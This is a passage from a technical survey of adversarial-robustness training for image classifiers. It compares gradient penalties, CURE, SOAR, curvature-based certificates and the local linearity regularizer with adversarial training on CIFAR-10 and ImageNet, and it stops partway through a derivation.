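Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive and say adversarial training is ahead by about 5 points. That is fair at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but at 8/255 the network adversarially trained for that budget is 12.7 points ahead.

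On ImageNet they used an ℓ2 penalty and counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. Even so, accuracy with the stronger penalty fell from 89.7% on clean images to 47.2% under perturbations of size 2/255 and 4.1% at 8/255. They did not have enough compute for multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet, so they could compare these results only with an undefended network.

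### The 2024 ImageNet result

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues went back to double backpropagation and clean images, with the objective

0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · ε‖g‖₁, where ε = 4/255.

The penalty's weight relative to the loss is 1.5ε, somewhat more than the ε that corresponds to training on FGSM images alone. Training started from a pretrained Swin-B and ran for 100 epochs, largely following a recipe that had produced state-of-the-art adversarially trained networks. The baseline was PGD-3 adversarial training from a pretrained checkpoint.

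| Test images | Gradient penalty | PGD-3 training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.78% | 77.20% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 72.04% | 72.46% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 66.20% | 67.38% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 51.58% | 56.12% |

(The last figure is 56.16% in other tables in the study.) The gap widens from 0.4 to 4.5 points as the budget grows, as expected from a method that matches adversarial training only to first order. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

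The penalized network took 1.848 seconds per batch, 37% less than the 2.943 for PGD-3 training, while ordinary training took 0.749. The three methods needed 2.5, 4 and 1 forward-backward passes, respectively. FGSM training needs only 2, so comparing the penalty with FGSM is a fairer test of its value. In a separate run, FGSM training with a random start collapsed at epoch 43, and just before that it was 0.8 points behind the penalty under PGD-10, while the penalized network never collapsed.

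Gradient masking is the obvious worry with a method that shrinks gradients, and several checks speak against it here:

- Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points.
- PGD-100 images made against the adversarially trained network left the penalized one at 63.59% accuracy, while PGD-100 run directly against it left 54%. If its gradients had been misleading, the transferred images would probably have been the stronger attack.
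- Accuracy fell smoothly toward zero as the budget grew.

The result on CIFAR-10 is less convincing. With a small residual network at 8/255, the penalty gave 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for adversarial training. The advantage in clean accuracy depends on a weak baseline. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) reports 81.62% clean accuracy and 51.06% under PGD-20 for a network of similar size trained with PGD-10, while the adversarially trained baseline from 2024 had 48.85% under PGD-50.

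The penalty also made the loss closer to linear, although the objective has no term for linearity. To measure linearity, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues drew two random perturbations within the budget and a random point on the line between them. The local linearity error is the squared difference between the loss at that point and the value interpolated from the two ends, which is zero for a linear loss. Over 10,000 validation images, it averaged 0.00355 after ordinary training, 0.0000186 with the gradient penalty and 0.0000082 after adversarial training.

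Part of this drop only reflects a flatter loss, because dividing the whole loss by ten would divide the error by a hundred. The ratio of curvature to gradient size does not change under such scaling, and it also fell, from roughly 10,000 to 2.15 with the penalty and 2.17 after adversarial training. But this ratio is measured only at the clean image, where the penalty acts. The linearity error covers the region around that image, and the penalized network's average error was still more than twice the adversarially trained network's.

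Moving the penalty away from the clean image narrowed the gap. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned with the penalty applied at images with added Gaussian noise, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.66% to 52.04%. With the penalty at PGD-3 images, it reached 56.49%, but that run started from the adversarially trained network and no longer saved computation.

Training can also control the gradient's direction instead of its size. A model trained to align the gradient of a class score with the edges in the image, with no penalty on the size of any gradient, reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack.

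### Why smooth activations matter

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance of earlier gradient penalties on ImageNet to the activation function. They took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU, which are smooth functions of similar shape, and fine-tuned each version for three epochs to recover its accuracy. They then trained every version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or PGD-3.

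| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | PGD-3: clean | PGD-3: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU added about 23 points of robust accuracy under the penalty and one point under adversarial training.

A single hidden unit shows how the activation function affects training with this penalty. Suppose the output is v·σ(wx + b), where σ is the activation. Its slope with respect to x is vw·σ′(wx + b), and the derivative of that slope with respect to b is vw·σ″(wx + b). For a ReLU, σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the penalty's gradient with respect to b is zero on either side of it, even though an update that pushes the unit across the kink changes the slope abruptly by vw. With a smooth activation, σ″ is nonzero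 around the bend, so the gradient there reflects the effect of b. Adversarial training does not have this problem, because it differentiates the loss at the perturbed image and never differentiates a gradient.

The ReLU network lost even its clean accuracy, which means that it failed to train. The penalty can still work with ReLUs, as it did in Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks, which used a finite difference in place of double backpropagation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that the penalty needed an adaptive optimizer and a small initial learning rate even with smooth activations, which may explain some of the earlier failures.

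For adversarial training itself, smoothness seems to matter less than how sharply the activation bends. Singla, Singla and colleagues studied robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines late in training while it keeps rising on training images. On CIFAR-10, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images was 33.21 points with ReLU and 7.24 with SiLU, which curves gently. LiSHT, which is smooth but sharply curved, had a gap of 45.06 points. LeakyReLU has a kink, but its slope can change by less than ReLU's, and with a slope of 0.5 on the negative side the gap was 4.03 points.

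A smaller gap did not mean a more robust network, however. Final robust test accuracy was 48.91% for SiLU and 49.25% for ReLU, so the gap was smaller mainly because the SiLU network fitted its training images less well. In a related family of activations, x · sigmoid(βx), raising β from 0.5 to 10 makes the bend 20 times sharper. This change raised robust test accuracy from 45.24% to 50.63%, but it also widened the gap from 1.76 to 38.57 points.

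Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found an optimum in between. They varied the activation's maximum second derivative under three forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when it was between 4 and 10. The activation with β = 10 has a maximum second derivative of 5, which is inside that range, while SiLU's is 0.5 and GeLU's is about 0.8. They trained each setting only once, so the edges of the range are rough. They explain the optimum through the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, whereas the penalties target curvature with respect to the input. The best range for a gradient penalty could well be lower, because double backpropagation works badly as the activation approaches a ReLU.

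## Curvature penalties, from CURE to certified bounds

A gradient penalty reduces the slope of the loss at the training image, but the loss can still curve a few pixel levels away. Curvature penalties reduce that curvature directly. The best known is CURE (curvature regularization), which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used to test whether low curvature explains the robustness of adversarially trained networks.

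### Deriving the CURE penalty

The derivation starts from the eigenvalues ν₁, …, ν_d of the input Hessian H. To make all of them small, whatever their sign, CURE penalizes the sum of their squares:

L = ν₁² + ν₂² + … + ν_d².

Computing this sum directly would require the whole Hessian. A random vector z avoids this. Let every entry of z be an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying z by H scales its component along each eigenvector uᵢ by νᵢ, so

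‖Hz‖² = ν₁²(u₁ᵀz)² + … + ν_d²(u_dᵀz)².

Each (uᵢᵀz)² averages 1, so the average of ‖Hz‖² over many draws of z is exactly L. Replacing Hz with a finite difference of gradients gives

L ≈ (1/h²) · average of ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Each draw of z requires one more gradient computation, and a few draws give a poor estimate. If a single eigenvalue ν dominates, as the curvature profiles suggest, one draw gives ν² times the square of a standard normal variable. About a quarter of the time, this is less than a tenth of the true value.

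Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore gave up on the average and chose one direction per image in which they expected high curvature. Earlier studies had found that the loss curves strongly along its gradient, and their own overlap measurements agreed. Because they were defending against ℓ∞ attacks, they used the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1:

z = sign(g) / ‖sign(g)‖₂.

Using the gradient itself gave almost identical results. With the factor 1/h² folded into the penalty's weight γ, the training objective becomes

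ℓ(x) + γ ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

CURE moves the image in the same direction as FGSM but uses the new point differently. FGSM training lowers the loss at the new point, which a network can achieve by bending the loss so that it is low at that one point. CURE penalizes the difference between the gradients at the original and new points, so that bend raises the penalty. CURE can still miss a loss that bends between the two points and then bends back, because it doesn't measure the gradient in between.

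Like the local linearity error, the penalty shrinks when the loss merely gets flatter. Halving every gradient near the image cuts the penalty to a quarter.

### The recipe and the scale of h

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE to normally trained networks, fine-tuning them for 20 epochs with the Adam optimizer and a learning rate that fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. The weight γ was 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for the much larger WideResNet-28x10. They raised h linearly from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs, then held it there. Where the loss is smooth, the penalty grows as h², so the ramp phases in the penalty's strength as well as its reach. At h = 0.3, the penalty is 25 times weaker than at 1.5.

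The distance that h = 1.5 moves a pixel depends on the pixel scale. For a CIFAR-10 image, sign(g) has length √3072 ≈ 55, so each entry of hz is ±0.027. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give their pixel range as 0 to 255. If that range is right, CURE moves each pixel by 0.027 of a level, about 300 times less than the budget of 8. Hardly any ReLU would switch over that distance, so the penalty would measure little more than the softmax curvature. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, the same h moves each one by 6.9 levels, close to the full budget.

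Their curvature measurements fit the 0-to-1 pixel scale much better. The axis of their CIFAR-10 curvature plot reaches 4, and with an eigenvalue of 4 the quadratic approximation of the loss rises from 0 to log 2 over a distance of 0.59. On the 0-to-1 scale, that distance is about 2.7 levels per pixel if spread evenly, which is plausible for a network whose accuracy fell to 0.2% under a four-level PGD-20 attack. On the 0-to-255 scale, it would be a hundredth of a level per pixel. By comparison, Finlay and Oberman's ordinary network still classified 29.2% of images correctly under a two-level attack.

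CURE probably compares gradients at a distance near ε, but this is an inference from the plot and contradicts the stated pixel range. A third possibility is that the inputs were also divided by their standard deviation, a common preprocessing step, which would make the move roughly 1.7 levels. Anyone reimplementing CURE has to determine the input scale before using the published values of h and γ.

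### What CURE achieved

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with PGD-20 as the attack.

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the adversarial training figures from Mądry and colleagues' paper, so the two methods did not share a training pipeline. In the abstract, they describe CURE as "on par with adversarial training", which is generous for gaps of 7.4 and 4.4 points. Later they call the results slightly worse.

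On SVHN, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with CURE, setting h = 1.25 and raising γ from 4 to 8 and then 12. Accuracy under PGD-10 at a budget of 12 levels rose from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. CURE's clean accuracy was also lower than adversarial training's, at 91.1% compared with 93%.

To check for gradient masking, they attacked the WideResNet with more PGD steps. PGD-40 and PGD-100 both left 41.1% accuracy, 0.3 points below PGD-20. They also ran SPSA, which estimates slopes from loss values at random nearby points instead of using the network's gradients, and it left 44.5%. When gradients are misleading, an attack that doesn't use them is often stronger than PGD, but here SPSA was weaker. On a batch of 1,000 images, the two attacks also reached similar final losses for all but a few images. These were good checks for 2018, though AutoAttack did not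 exist yet.

### How much of adversarial training's robustness is curvature?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the drop in curvature is the "driving effect" behind adversarial training's robustness rather than a by-product. Their best evidence is that adversarial accuracy rose from 0.0% to 36.3% and 41.4% without training on adversarial images. They also tracked 1,000 images during fine-tuning and saw accuracy under PGD-20 rise as curvature fell. The penalty acts along one direction per image, but the estimated sum of all squared eigenvalues fell too. After fine-tuning, the curvature profile closely resembled that of the adversarially fine-tuned network.

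The CURE result is much better evidence than the earlier before-and-after comparison, because the training objective added only a penalty on the change in the gradient to the ordinary loss. It still does not isolate curvature. Smaller gradients also lower the penalty, so CURE may have worked partly as a gradient penalty, and the reported curves show curvature and accuracy but not gradient size. In ImageNet experiments, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalized only gradient size, and curvature collapsed anyway. In practice the two quantities seem to fall together whichever one is penalized.

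The remaining gap to adversarial training is also a problem for the claim. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may have higher-order effects that a second-order analysis misses, or that they may have chosen γ and h badly. The claim would hold if better tuning closed the gap, but would be limited if higher-order effects caused it, and their experiments do not distinguish these explanations. Read cautiously, the results suggest that making the gradient change less near the image is enough for most of the robustness that adversarial training had in the 2017 baseline.

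### SOAR: bounding the worst case to second order

CURE penalizes only the second-order term of the loss. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) derive a penalty from the first- and second-order terms together in *SOAR* (second-order adversarial regularizer).

They motivate it with a linear regression model that has many inputs, of which only one varies in the data while the others stay at zero. The weights on the unused inputs have no effect on the training loss, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values w. The trained model has zero loss and, because the gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, zero input gradient. But an attacker who moves every unused input by ε can raise the loss to ½ε²‖w‖₁². A gradient penalty is zero at this solution and does not penalize the weakness, because the entire increase in loss comes from the second-order term.

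For a general network, SOAR approximates the largest loss within the budget. It collects the gradient and Hessian into one matrix M with d + 1 rows, so that the quadratic approximation becomes

ℓ(x) + ½ δ′ᵀMδ′ − ½, where δ′ is δ with a 1 appended.

Maximizing this over an ℓ∞ budget is NP-hard. Ma and colleagues therefore enlarge the budget to the ℓ2 ball that encloses it, whose radius is √d · ε, or 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. Within that ball, the quadratic approximation is at most

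ℓ(x) + ½(dε² + 1)‖M‖ − ½,

where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. They replace ‖M‖ with the average of ‖Mz‖ over random normal vectors z and estimate it with a single draw and a finite difference. Drawing 100 vectors in place of one left the average loss practically unchanged.

In the last replacement, the proof wrongly treats the average of ‖Mz‖ as equal to the Frobenius norm of M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The average of ‖Mz‖² equals the square of that norm, but the average of ‖Mz‖ can be up to 20% smaller than the norm. The result is therefore not strictly an upper bound. This probably matters little compared with the slack from the enlarged budget. At the end of training, PGD found an average loss of 7.0 within the ℓ∞ budget and 20.15 within the enclosing ball.

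Ma and colleagues found a more serious problem when they computed the penalty at clean images. The trained network became almost 100% confident in every prediction. At that confidence the gradient and Hessian of the loss vanish, as they do for a logistic classifier, so the penalty no longer has any effect. The network had 91.73% accuracy on clean images and 89.24% under PGD-20, a level of robustness that would have far exceeded that of any adversarially trained network if it were real. PGD-20 images made against a separate, undefended network cut its accuracy to 2.86%.

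Ma and colleagues addressed this by computing the loss and the penalty at a point that a one-step attack reaches with half the budget, where the network is less confident. The final version of SOAR therefore trains partly on adversarial images, so its results no longer show what regularization can do alone. With this change, accuracy under the transferred attack was 79.25%. They compared this version with PGD-10 training on a ResNet-10 at ε = 8/255, averaging three runs. The last four rows of the table show results for the four attacks in AutoAttack.

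| Attack | SOAR | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 87.95% | 80.64% |
| PGD-20 | 56.06% | 42.86% |
| PGD-1000 | 54.69% | 42.17% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 53.40% | 41.57% |
| Targeted APGD on logit differences | 18.25% | 38.99% |
| Targeted FAB | 20.22% | 39.68% |
| Square | 35.94% | 47.84% |

APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, and Square uses only the network's output scores. SOAR's accuracy is more than 10 points higher than adversarial training's when the attack maximizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the loss used in training. When the attack maximizes a difference between logits instead, SOAR's accuracy is less than half that of adversarial training. An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so SOAR's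 accuracy under the full ensemble is at most 18.25%.

Saturated confidence is a likely cause of SOAR's shortfall against the logit attack. Cross-entropy gradients shrink toward zero as the predicted probability approaches 1, but the gradients of logit differences do not. The final SOAR network averaged 97.71% confidence on clean test images, compared with 70.33% for the adversarially trained one. Ma and colleagues list some gradient masking as one explanation. They also suggest that SOAR overfits to cross-entropy attacks, or that the second-order approximation is too inaccurate at 8/255. The shortfall shrank to 7.5 points at 4/255 (52.64% versus 60.11%), which gives some support to the last explanation.

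They object that a defense built only on gradient masking would fall to 0% accuracy under a gradient-free attack, while SOAR kept 35.94% under Square. This is a fair reply to the claim that SOAR does nothing, but it does not make SOAR competitive. Their other checks were also misleading. Accuracy was 54.20% under PGD with 20 steps and 50 restarts, and 68.57% under SimBA, which, like Square, uses only output scores. Long PGD runs add little if they all maximize the same loss, and a gradient-free attack is informative only if it is strong.

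Ma and colleagues could not reproduce CURE's published accuracy with either its public code or their own implementation, so they compared SOAR with the published figures.

### From a curvature bound to a certificate

CURE and SOAR only estimate curvature at or near each training image, but a certificate requires a provable bound on curvature at every input an attacker could choose.

The argument uses logits instead of the loss. Let a be the lead, the logit of the correct class minus that of some other class, and suppose that no direction anywhere curves more than K. Moving a distance s from x can then lower the lead by at most ‖∇a‖s + ½Ks². The lead stays positive for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

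(√(‖∇a‖² + 2K·a) − ‖∇a‖) / K.

The smallest such distance over all the other classes is a certificate, meaning that no attack can cause an error within it. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) derive this closed form in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*.

For a lead of 3 and a slope of 1, the certificate is 3 when K = 0, 2 when K = 0.5 and 1 when K = 4. The formula has the same form as the lower bound in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' theorem, but it avoids that theorem's failures on linear classifiers. With K = 0 it gives the exact distance of 3, where the theorem gave 4.4. Doubling all the weights doubles both the lead and the slope, so the certificate stays at 3, as it should.

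Finding the nearest point on the decision boundary is hard in general, because the lead a(x′) is not a convex function of the image x′. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* computes a certificate numerically by minimizing ½‖x′ − x‖² + η·a(x′) over all images x′. The squared-distance term has curvature 1 in every direction, so if η is small enough compared with the curvature bound, the sum is convex and a solver can find its true minimum. Every such η gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, and the method keeps the largest. If the solution lies exactly on the boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example. This happened for 44.17% of MNIST test images on a two-layer network and 19.53% on a four-layer network, both trained with a curvature penalty.

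The bound K is computed from the network's weights. Each layer contributes at most the product of the weight norms before and after it, times the largest second derivative of the activation. ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so the networks use sigmoid or softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU. The training penalty is γK. Unlike CURE's penalty, it depends on the training image only through the choice of which two classes to compare. Curvature-based robust training (CRT) adds adversarial images, which it finds by solving the same kind of convex problem.

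Without the penalty, the curvature bound K grows so fast with depth that the certificates become useless. The average certified distance on MNIST was 0.485 for two layers, 0.069 for three and 0.0045 for four, although all three networks had about 98% clean accuracy. Training with the penalty at γ = 0.01 and no adversarial images raised the four-layer average to 1.05. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from 0.00% to 89.61%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.39% to 97.41%. Part of this improvement comes from a tighter bound, which the penalty also encourages, so the unpenalized networks were probably more robust than their certified distances indicate.

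At the larger radius of 1.58, CRT certified 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% of MNIST images using networks with two, three and four layers. Earlier certified training methods reached about 45% at each depth. On Fashion-MNIST, the advantage was smaller, with 49.6% against 48.08% at four layers. All the networks were fully connected, with 1,024 units per layer. The main comparison leaves out CIFAR-10 because fully connected networks classify it poorly.

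### Certificates on CIFAR-10

Entesari and colleagues extended the approach to convolutional and residual networks by bounding curvature one layer at a time. If one function g feeds into another function f, the slope of the combination changes for two reasons: g's own slope changes, and f's slope changes as its input moves. In symbols,

K(f after g) ≤ K(g) · S(f) + K(f) · S(g)²,

where S is the largest slope. If g has a slope of at most 2 and a curvature of at most 1, and f has a slope of at most 3 and a curvature of at most 0.5, the combined curvature is at most 1·3 + 0.5·4 = 5. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a bound for the whole network, which again serves as a training penalty. The rule needs only a limit on how fast the slope changes, so it also covers activations whose second derivative is undefined at isolated points. Fixing one end of the comparison at the image in question tightens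 the bound further.

They compared their penalty with CRM and SLL, two certified training methods that bound only the slope. The last three columns give certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii.

| Network and training | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 0.7M weights: CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| Convolutional, 0.7M weights: curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
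| Fully connected, 4M weights: CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected, 4M weights: curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| Slope limited to 1, 1M weights: SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| Slope limited to 1, 1M weights: SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The penalty improves certified accuracy in every pairing, but it lowers the SLL network's clean accuracy by 4 points. The convolutional network reached 79.95% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so obtaining its certificates lowers clean accuracy by almost 19 points.

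The same curvature bound can also prove that an image is vulnerable without running an attack. If the lead falls steeply enough and the bound on K is small enough, the lead must reach zero within a known distance. For one six-layer network with 56.19% clean accuracy, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% of the test images as robust at 36/255 and proved that another 6.45% were correctly classified but vulnerable. The robust accuracy therefore lies between 47.16% and 49.74%. Accuracy under PGD was 48.46%, which lowers the upper limit further because every successful attack also proves an image vulnerable. Few of the local penalties come with such tight bounds on their true robustness.

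But the radii are tiny compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels per pixel. If all the pixels may change, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees safety only against changes of about 0.65 levels per pixel, and 108/255 guarantees about 2 levels. The networks are also small. A WideResNet-28x10 has about 36 million weights, nine times as many as the largest network in the table. So far, provable curvature bounds can certify small networks against small perturbations, but they cannot yet certify the large networks used to compare CURE with adversarial training.

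### Curvature rate regularization

Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, goes beyond second derivatives and measures how quickly the size of a function's input derivatives grows from one order to the next. Each differentiation of sin(ωx) multiplies the size by ω, so its curvature rate is log ω, and faster oscillation gives a higher rate. For a network, Poschl estimates the rate by fitting a line to the logarithm of the derivative sizes at orders one to four. Curvature rate regularization adds a penalty on these derivatives to the training loss.

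The definition has a problem for functions other than waves. Poschl equates the rate with −log R for functions with a power series, where R is the series' radius of convergence. For 1/(1 − x), R is 1, so the rate should be 0, but the paper also gives its rate as infinite. The infinite rate follows from the definition, because the derivatives of this function grow like factorials.

Poschl tested the penalty on Two Moons, a toy problem with two inputs, and on MNIST with a small convolutional network. On Two Moons with 30% of the labels corrupted, the penalty cut the curvature rate by 41% while test error rose only from 32.25% to 32.47%. On MNIST, Poschl compared the penalty with sharpness-aware minimization, which flattens the loss with respect to the weights. Accuracy was nearly the same (99.27% against 99.31%), and the gap between the network's confidence and its actual accuracy fell from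 0.0040 to 0.0029. Thirty epochs of training took 646 seconds instead of 235.

Poschl ran no adversarial attacks and leaves robustness to future work, so these results give no reason yet to expect a defense. They do give a reason for caution about curvature penalties in general. On MNIST with 20% corrupted labels, a strong penalty on the first derivative alone produced the flattest network in the comparison and the lowest accuracy, 89.37%. Penalizing the second through fourth derivatives at the same strength reached 95.33% accuracy.

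## The local linearity regularizer (LLR)

CURE compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at one fixed point nearby, so it can miss curvature elsewhere within the perturbation budget. The local linearity regularizer (LLR), which Qin and colleagues published in 2019, instead searches around each training image for the perturbation at which the loss departs furthest from its linear prediction, and penalizes the gap there.

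### The linearity violation and the bound

Write ∇ℓ(x) for the input gradient. The linear prediction of the loss after a perturbation δ is ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x), and the linearity violation is its distance from the true loss:

g(δ; x) = |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|.

The largest violation within the budget is the local linearity measure:

γ(ε, x) = max g(δ; x), taken over all δ within the budget.

Earlier, g denoted the input gradient and γ the weight of CURE's penalty, but g(δ; x) and γ have different meanings here. A smaller γ means a more linear loss, and γ is zero only if the loss is exactly linear throughout the budget. Finlay and Oberman's ω(ε) is similar but measures only how far the loss rises above its linear prediction. γ also accounts for drops below the prediction, which are harmless in themselves but can mislead a gradient-based attack.

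The bound on the change in loss takes two lines to prove. Adding and subtracting the linear term gives

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)].

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the bracket has absolute value g(δ; x), which is at most γ. So for every δ within the budget,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

This bound involves no quadratic approximation, unlike the theorem behind CURE. But it requires the true γ, and a search gives only a lower bound on γ. The bound therefore motivates the penalty but does not certify the trained network.

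A loss with a single input shows what each term does. Let the loss at the image be 0.2, its slope 3 and the budget 0.1, and let c be the second derivative, so that

ℓ(x + δ) = 0.2 + 3δ + ½cδ².

The linear term adds at most 0.3, and γ is ½c · 0.1². With c = 20, γ is 0.1 and the worst loss is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. This is below log 2 ≈ 0.693, the loss above which a two-class model misclassifies the image. With c = 40, γ is 0.2 and the worst loss is 0.7, so the attack succeeds. A gradient penalty would be the same in both cases, because the slope at the image is always 3.

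The loss is highest at δ = +0.1, but the linearity violation is equally large at δ = −0.1, where the loss for c = 20 falls to zero. The search may well end at that second point, which is harmless to the classifier. LLR trains the network to have a predictable loss at whichever point the search finds, whereas adversarial training needs a point where the loss is high.

### How γ changes with the number of attack steps

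Qin and colleagues arrived at their penalty by measuring γ in adversarially trained networks. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 PGD steps per update. Throughout training, they estimated γ on the training images with a 50-step search. They then tested the trained networks with Multi-Targeted, a PGD attack that makes a separate attempt for each wrong class.

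| PGD steps in training | Order of magnitude of γ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

A violation of 10 is very large for a log loss, since a loss of 10 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.00005. The networks trained with one or two steps had learned to mask their gradients. Going from two steps to four removed most of the non-linearity and produced nearly all the robustness, while twelve more steps added only 0.23 points.

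Low γ and robustness appear together in these runs, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other. The failure at two steps also depends on the training recipe, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion later reached 48.43% with two steps, under a different attack. The relation may also be looser for single-step training. In experiments with a simple network, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found that high local linearity might be enough to prevent the collapse of FGSM training but was not necessary.

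### The objective and the search

LLR penalizes both terms of the bound. Its training objective is

w · ℓ(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |δ_LLRᵀ∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ_LLR is the perturbation with the largest violation, and w, λ and μ are weights. The formula in the paper leaves out w, but the experiments used it. Qin and colleagues chose λ and μ by trying many values.

| Experiment | w | λ | μ | Search steps |
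|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 or 15 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 10 |

Each weight update has three stages:

1. Start from a random δ, with every entry drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of g(δ; x) with respect to δ, take a step that increases g, and clip δ back into the budget. Repeat for the chosen number of steps.
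3. Hold δ fixed, compute the objective with this δ in both penalty terms, and update the weights.

The gradient in the second stage is ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x) where the loss lies above its linear prediction, and the negative of that where it lies below. CURE penalizes this same difference of gradients, but here it sets the search direction. It is zero at δ = 0, so the search needs a random start. The gradient at x stays the same during the search, so each step needs only one new gradient, as in PGD. The pseudocode has a minus sign in the update, which would make the search reduce g, so a reimplementation needs a plus.

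The weight update needs double backpropagation, since both penalty terms contain ∇ℓ(x). The networks use softplus activations because the penalty assumes a smooth loss.

The networks use batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network by the average and spread of the current batch. Qin and colleagues compute these statistics on the clean images and reuse them for the perturbed ones, because otherwise part of the measured violation would come from a change in the rescaling. They also raise ε gradually from zero, over 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet at 4/255.

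The choice of δ_LLR in the gradient term is harder to justify. The bound has to hold for every δ, so the matching penalty would be the largest linear term in the budget, ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper by Qin and colleagues, objected to this step. Two inputs are enough to see the problem. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and

ℓ(x + δ) = 0.3 + δ₁ + δ₂ + 5(δ₁ − δ₂)².

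The violation reaches its maximum of 0.2 when the inputs move in opposite directions, as at δ = (0.1, −0.1). The linear term is zero there, so the gradient penalty is also zero, even though raising both inputs by 0.1 would increase the loss by 0.2.

The method probably works better on real networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an overlap between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature, so a search for the largest violation should tend to move along the gradient, where the linear term is large.

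### Why γ could be enough on its own

A linear loss can still be steep, but Qin and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, penalizing γ alone is sufficient when the loss is cross-entropy, the log loss for any number of classes. They prove this by factorizing a matrix, but the same result can be derived from a variance.

Suppose first that the logits are exactly linear in the input, and let Δz be the change in the logits that δ causes. Let m be the average of the entries of Δz, weighted by the class probabilities p. The linear term of the loss is then

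δᵀ∇ℓ(x) = m − Δz_y,

where y is the correct class. In words, the loss rises to the extent that the correct class's logit falls behind the average.

The second-order term of the loss is half the variance of the entries of Δz, again weighted by p. This variance equals δᵀGδ, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. G is a substitute for the Hessian that treats the network as linear and keeps only the curvature of the softmax and the logarithm. For a ReLU network, G equals the exact Hessian formula that Singla, Wallace and colleagues derived.

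A variance is a sum of non-negative contributions, one per class. The correct class contributes p_y(Δz_y − m)², which is p_y times the square of the linear term. The whole variance is at least this large, so

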